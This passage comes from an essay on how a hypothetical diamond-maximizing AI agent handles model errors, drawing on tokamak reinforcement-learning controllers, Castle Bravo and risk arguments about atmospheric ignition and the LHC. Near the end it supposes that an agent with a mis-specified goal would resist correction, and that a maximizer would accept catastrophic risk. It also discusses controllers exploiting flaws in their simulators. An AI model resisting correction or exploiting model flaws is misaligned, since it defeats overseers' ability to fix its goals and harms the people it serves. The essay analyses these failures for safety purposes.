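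Overrating a reactor does harm if the agent could instead build a solar workshop that is certain to score 0.7. The agent compares 0.7 with the reactor's estimated 0.82, builds the reactor and gets 0.5. If the 1,000 reactors were the only options, the error would do no harm, since they are all equally good. *Valuing Winners* (2026) shows that the right correction depends on whether the decision-maker needs to find the best option or to estimate what the chosen option is worth. An agent choosing between a well-understood technology and a large family of speculative ones needs a good estimate of what the top-rated speculative one is worth.

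The selection also favours machines that the agent understands poorly. Suppose 500 of the designs are conventional, with prediction errors of 0.02, and 500 are exotic, with prediction errors of 0.1. All are still worth 0.5. The best-looking conventional design will appear to be worth about 0.56 and the best-looking exotic one about 0.80. The agent will therefore almost always build an exotic design, and a more thorough search makes this worse.

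Smith and Winkler's remedy is to pull each estimate back towards what is typical for plans of its kind, and to do so more strongly where the estimate is less reliable. If true scores vary around 0.5 with a standard deviation of τ, and the estimate has an error of σ, the corrected value is

0.5 + [τ² / (τ² + σ²)] × (estimate − 0.5)

With τ equal to 0.05, an exotic design estimated at 0.80 drops to 0.56 and a conventional one estimated at 0.60 drops only to 0.59, so the conventional design is now the better choice. The correction works if the agent knows σ. For a machine that operates where nobody has taken measurements, σ may be as uncertain as the score. The errors may also be correlated. If every design depends on the same mistaken reaction rate, all the estimates shift together and comparing them won't reveal the mistake.

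### Controllers trained on imperfect models

A planner that searches a flawed model for high scores may find plans that score well only because the model is wrong. In *Offline Reinforcement Learning for Rotation Profile Control in Tokamaks*, Sonker, Farre Kaga and colleagues (2026) call it model exploitation when a controller does well in simulation but fails on the real system because the model was inaccurate or overconfident. The reward can be entirely correct, but the agent fails to get it. This differs from placing a photograph in front of a webcam, where the agent does obtain the high reward and the fault is in the reward itself.

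Fusion research provides some evidence on how serious such errors are. A tokamak is a doughnut-shaped machine that confines plasma with magnetic fields. Several groups have trained tokamak controllers by reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward. The rewards depend on properties of the plasma, such as its position, current or rotation, so the evaluation domain lies inside the operating regime. These studies can therefore show how much bad predictions harm the performance of an agent with a measurable goal, but not whether a goal about cold, solid matter survives the use of a hot machine. None of the controllers had to decide whether to build such a machine.

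In *Magnetic control of tokamak plasmas through deep reinforcement learning* (2022), Degrave, Felici and colleagues trained controllers in a simulator and ran them without further adjustment on a tokamak in Lausanne. A controller set the voltages of 19 magnetic coils 10,000 times a second. In a basic test, the typical error was 0.62 kiloamperes in the plasma's current and 0.75 centimetres in its outline, within the targets of 5 kiloamperes and 2 centimetres.

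They knew that their simulator represented some conditions badly, and used what they call "learned-region avoidance" to keep the controller out of them. The reward discouraged such conditions, and the simulation stopped with a large penalty if the plasma reached certain limits. They also varied the plasma's pressure, resistance and current profile between training runs without giving the controller the values, so it had to learn to handle the whole range.

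In later experiments, control became less accurate when conditions moved outside the range used in training. Subbotin, Sorokin and colleagues (2025) tested controllers on DIII-D, a tokamak in San Diego. They had trained the first ones mostly on simulated plasmas that had no external heating and cooled during each run. On the real machine, the errors in the plasma's outline and centre stayed below 2 centimetres at low pressure but grew as the pressure rose. To train a second series of controllers, they kept the pressure steady within each simulated run and varied it widely between runs. With these controllers, the errors no longer grew with pressure.

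Xing, Ma and colleagues (2026) report a similar experience on a Chinese machine in *Reinforcement learning for vertical position control on the EXL-50U spherical tokamak*. Their controller kept the plasma stable in more than ten runs, usually with an average error of 1 to 5 millimetres while the current was steady. In one run they left it in control as the current fell, and the plasma drifted and oscillated during a period they label "model mismatch". These failures are milder than model exploitation, because training had not pushed the controllers towards the conditions they handled badly.

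A result from an October 2026 simulation may be closer to exploitation. In *Reinforcement Learning Controllers for Fusion Scenario Development*, Adishchev, Nurgaliev and colleagues (2026) trained a controller to start up plasmas in a simulated version of EAST, a tokamak in Hefei. The hardest step is forming a divertor configuration, in which the magnetic field steers escaping plasma away from the main wall. The controller formed this configuration in 86 per cent of 1,024 scenarios, held it for more than half a second in 67 per cent, and kept it until the end of the 1.2-second run in 58 per cent. Most failures occurred at high target currents, some of which may be physically impossible to reach.

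In the three runs the paper describes in detail, the safety factor at the centre of the plasma settles at 0.5 to 0.6. The safety factor is the number of times a magnetic field line circles the doughnut-shaped plasma the long way for each time it circles the short way. In real tokamaks, a central value below one usually sets off an instability that repeatedly mixes the core and pushes the value back up. A steady 0.5 may therefore be possible only in the simulator.

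The paper refers readers to its discussion section on this point, but the discussion doesn't mention it. The controller receives the central safety factor as an input, but the reward doesn't depend on it and no stopping rule covers it. A stopping rule does cover the safety factor at the edge, which stayed far above the rule's limit. Adishchev and colleagues also assume for the study that the simulator is accurate. None of this proves that the controller benefited from a flaw, and only a test on the real machine could show whether the success rates would hold there.

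### The lithium-7 in Castle Bravo

The Castle Bravo nuclear test shows how much damage one wrong assumption can do when everyone agrees on what the measurement means. The United States exploded the hydrogen bomb at Bikini Atoll on 1 March 1954. Its designers expected a yield of about 6 megatons, equivalent to 6 million tonnes of TNT. The actual yield was 15 megatons, the largest of any American test.

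The bomb's fuel was a compound of lithium and deuterium. About 40 per cent of the lithium was lithium-6, which produces tritium when it absorbs a neutron, and the tritium then fuses with the deuterium. The rest was lithium-7, which the designers treated as almost inert. But a neutron with more than about 2.8 million electronvolts of energy can split lithium-7 into tritium and helium and still leave a free neutron. The bomb produced huge numbers of these neutrons, so it made far more tritium than the designers expected. The extra fusion also released more neutrons, which split more of the uranium around the fuel.

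Radioactive fallout reached inhabited islands, and the authorities took days to evacuate them. It also fell on a Japanese fishing boat with a crew of 23, one of whom died that September.

Everyone involved agreed on what a megaton was, and instruments measured the yield soon after the explosion. The error came from a single omission in the designers' model, rather than from thousands of small ones adding up. They had left out one reaction, which occurred under conditions that the bomb itself created. Yields could also fall short of predictions. Koon, another bomb in the same series, yielded 110 kilotons when its designers had expected about a megaton.

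The same reaction matters to the maximizer because neutrons that reach its reactor's lithium lining can also split lithium-7, and the neutron left over can make more tritium from lithium-6. Suppose a lining produces 105 tritium atoms for every 100 that the reactor burns, but an agent that neglects lithium-7 predicts 95. The agent would expect to run out of fuel and might build the solar workshop instead. It would then make 700 tonnes less diamond because of the same mistake that led Bravo's designers to underestimate the bomb's power.

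### Pessimism, ensembles and small trials

One remedy is for the agent to lower its estimates for plans whose results it can't predict well. Suppose its models' estimates of the reactor's chance of working range from 20 to 70 per cent, with an average of 45. The reactor would make 1,000 tonnes if it worked, so the agent expects 450 tonnes from it, against a certain 300 from solar power. An agent that relies on its most pessimistic model expects only 200 tonnes from the reactor and chooses solar. This protects it from the optimizer's curse, but if the average is right, it gives up an expected 150 tonnes.

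The agent therefore has to decide how pessimistic to be, and that may require experiments. In *Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning for Tokamak Control*, Char, Abbate and colleagues (2023) chose not to penalise uncertain predictions on DIII-D, partly because they would have had to tune the penalty on the real machine, where they had little time.

Sonker and colleagues report that penalties made their controllers for the plasma's rotation too cautious. Their chosen method, which had no penalty, had an error of 29.5, while a well-known method with a penalty had an error of 84.6. This is weak evidence against penalising uncertainty, because the team measured both errors in the learned models, not on the tokamak, and a controller that exploits a model's mistakes would do well in such a test. Another method that penalises uncertainty had an error of 33.0, almost as low as the chosen method's.

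It also matters where the designer puts the penalty. Degrave and colleagues put theirs in the reward, and Tracey, Michi and colleagues (2023) note in *Towards practical reinforcement learning for tokamak magnetic control* that rewards can steer a controller away from conditions that the simulator models less well. That suits a controller whose training ends before anyone uses it. But a maximizer that keeps learning would continue to avoid high-pressure plasma even after it had learned to predict it, because the reward would have made a limitation of today's model a permanent part of the goal. If the penalty applied to the agent's predictions instead, it would shrink as the evidence improved.

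An agent can estimate its uncertainty by training an ensemble of models that fit the same data in different ways and seeing where they disagree. Sonker and colleagues trained 25 models on about 18,000 past runs of the DIII-D tokamak and picked one at random for each simulated run, so that the controller had to work with all of them. On the real machine, the plasma's rotation followed changes in the target but stayed a consistent distance from it, and at one point jumped near the core for reasons they could not identify. They attribute much of the gap between simulation and experiment to noisier measurements, which an ensemble of plasma models doesn't address.

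Char and colleagues also used an ensemble, and found that it was overconfident about later runs that weren't in its training data. One of their tests ended when the plasma became unstable and the controller lost it, although a software fault that exaggerated changes in heating power may have contributed. Models trained on the same data can also miss the same thing and still agree closely, as a hundred calculations of Bravo's yield would have if they had all ignored lithium-7.

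Feedback can correct some errors that nobody has explained. In simulation, Xing and colleagues designed a conventional controller using data from one run and tested it on another, where it held the plasma in the wrong place. They then added a term that grows for as long as an error persists, which reduced a time-weighted measure of the error by about 90 per cent. The model was still wrong, but the controller could measure the resulting error. The maximizer could correct a steady shortfall in power in the same way. Feedback would help less with an error in the reactor's basic design, because the agent could measure it only after the reactor was built.

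A small trial can reveal that sort of error earlier. Suppose a pilot plant costs the equivalent of 20 tonnes of diamond and shows reliably whether the full reactor would work. The agent builds the reactor if the pilot succeeds and the solar workshop if it fails, so it expects

0.45 × 1,000 + 0.55 × 300 − 20 = 595 tonnes

That is 145 tonnes more than it would expect from building the reactor straight away. The calculation depends on the pilot behaving like the full machine. The first DIII-D controllers would have passed a trial at low pressure, since their errors became noticeable only as the pressure rose. For Bravo, firing fast neutrons at lithium-7 in a laboratory and measuring the tritium could have been more informative than testing a smaller bomb.

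### Which mistakes the agent has reason to correct

The agent in this example builds the pilot plant because it expects to end up with more diamond, so it doesn't need a separate desire to understand reactors. The statistician I. J. Good proved a general version of this in 1967: an agent that maximizes expected utility never expects to lose by looking at free evidence before it decides. A mistake about lithium-7 leaves the agent with less diamond, so it has its own reason to find and correct the mistake.

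The factual mistake is bad by both the agent's standard and the designer's, but a mistake in the definition of diamond is bad only by the designer's. An instrument can measure how much of a crystal is carbon-13, but it can't determine whether those atoms should count. If the designer had kept the early three-neighbour rule, the agent would make graphite, and its measurements would confirm that it was succeeding. It would even have a reason to resist correction, because switching to diamond would reduce the amount of graphite it made.

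This is a good argument for worrying more about the definition, but it assumes that the agent has some doubt about its physics. Suppose the agent is 99 per cent sure that the reactor will work. It then expects 990 tonnes if it builds the reactor at once and 973 if it builds the pilot plant first, so it will skip the pilot plant, even if the true chance of success is 20 per cent. The agent values an experiment using the same model that the experiment is meant to test. In the extreme case, an agent like AIXI-atomic assigns zero probability to the truth, and no amount of evidence will change that.

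The contrast also depends on how the designer writes the goal. Instead of giving the agent a fixed rule, the designer could tell it to make whatever the designer would count as diamond after learning the relevant facts. Whether carbon-13 counts would then depend on a person's judgement, and the agent could gather evidence about that by asking. It would have the same reason to get the answer right as it has to understand its reactor. The designer would still have to choose whose judgement counts and under what conditions, and could not settle that choice by experiment.

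A reason to correct a mistake is also no use if the agent discovers the mistake too late. The Americans learned from Bravo quickly, and less than four weeks later they exploded Romeo, a bomb whose lithium was more than 90 per cent lithium-7. It yielded 11 megatons. They could learn from Bravo because it had destroyed part of an atoll but not the laboratories that would study the results.

### When nobody can repeat the trial

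In 1942, Edward Teller, one of the physicists designing the first nuclear weapons, raised the possibility that a nuclear explosion could make nitrogen nuclei in the air fuse, releasing enough heat to spread the reaction through the whole atmosphere. The physicists therefore had to consider a test that they could not repeat if it went wrong. Early calculations persuaded them that the atmosphere wouldn't ignite. *Ignition of the Atmosphere with Nuclear Bombs* (1946), by Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller, gave a fuller argument a year after the first bombs had exploded.

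They compared how fast burning air would gain energy from fusion with how fast it would lose energy as radiation. If the losses are greater at every temperature, the fire goes out. They assumed that nitrogen reacts much more readily than seemed likely, and still found that losses exceeded gains. The smallest ratio of losses to gains they calculated was about 1.6, at around a hundred billion degrees, which no bomb then under consideration could produce over a large enough volume. Electrons would also pass energy to light, which would increase the losses. They nevertheless recommended more work, because the argument was complex and had little experimental support.

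Eight years later, the calculation of Bravo's yield was wrong by a factor of 2.5, an error large enough to overcome a safety margin of 1.6. The comparison is a little unfair, since the margin already allowed for extreme assumptions about nitrogen, and later tests have borne out the conclusion. But the physicists of the 1940s couldn't have known which of their calculations had left something out.

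Toby Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg discuss this problem in *Probing the Improbable* (2010). When scientists argue that a disaster is extremely unlikely, the figure they give is the probability if their argument is sound. Let X be the disaster and A the statement that the argument is sound. The full probability is

P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

Suppose an argument puts a risk at one in a billion, but has a one-in-a-thousand chance of containing a serious flaw, and the risk would be one in ten thousand if it did. The possibility of a flaw then adds a risk of one in ten million, a hundred times the argument's figure. Making the calculation more precise barely reduces the total risk, because almost all of it comes from the possibility that the calculation is wrong. The flaw may be in the underlying theory, in the arithmetic, or in the model of the particular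 case, as it was with Bravo.

This severely restricts a maximizer that already has a lot to lose. With 10¹² tonnes at stake and only 700 to gain, it could accept a risk of at most about 7 in 10 billion. If it thinks its safety argument has a one-in-a-thousand chance of a flaw, the risk if there is a flaw must still be below about 7 in 10 million. The agent would need a second, independent argument to establish that.

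Before the Large Hadron Collider started up, some people feared that its collisions might create black holes or other objects that would destroy the Earth. In 2008, a safety group at CERN, which runs the collider, pointed out that cosmic rays have been striking the Earth at higher energies for billions of years. It estimated that nature had already carried out the equivalent of about 100,000 of the collider's research programmes without destroying the Earth. Relying on this evidence from nature requires much less theory than calculating what each possible particle would do.

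When a cosmic ray hits an atom in the air, the resulting particles move at nearly the speed of light and might pass through the Earth, whereas a collider could produce some slow enough to stay inside it. Physicists therefore also considered white dwarfs and neutron stars, which are dense enough to stop the fast particles and have lasted for billions of years.

The Earth's survival is also weaker evidence than it seems, because nobody would be alive to notice if it had been destroyed. In 2005, Tegmark and Bostrom proposed getting around this by looking at when the Earth formed. If such disasters were common, most observers would live on planets that formed early in the universe's history, but the Earth formed rather late. They concluded that such natural disasters destroy a planet like the Earth less than once in a billion years on average.

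Even a correct estimate of the risk wouldn't make the maximizer cautious by human standards. With 300 tonnes to lose and another 700 to gain from a dangerous machine, it would accept any chance of vacuum decay below 70 per cent. Better physics would help it judge more accurately whether the chance was 60 per cent or 80. A designer who thinks 60 per cent is far too high disagrees with the agent about what is worth protecting, and further experiments on the machine would not settle that.
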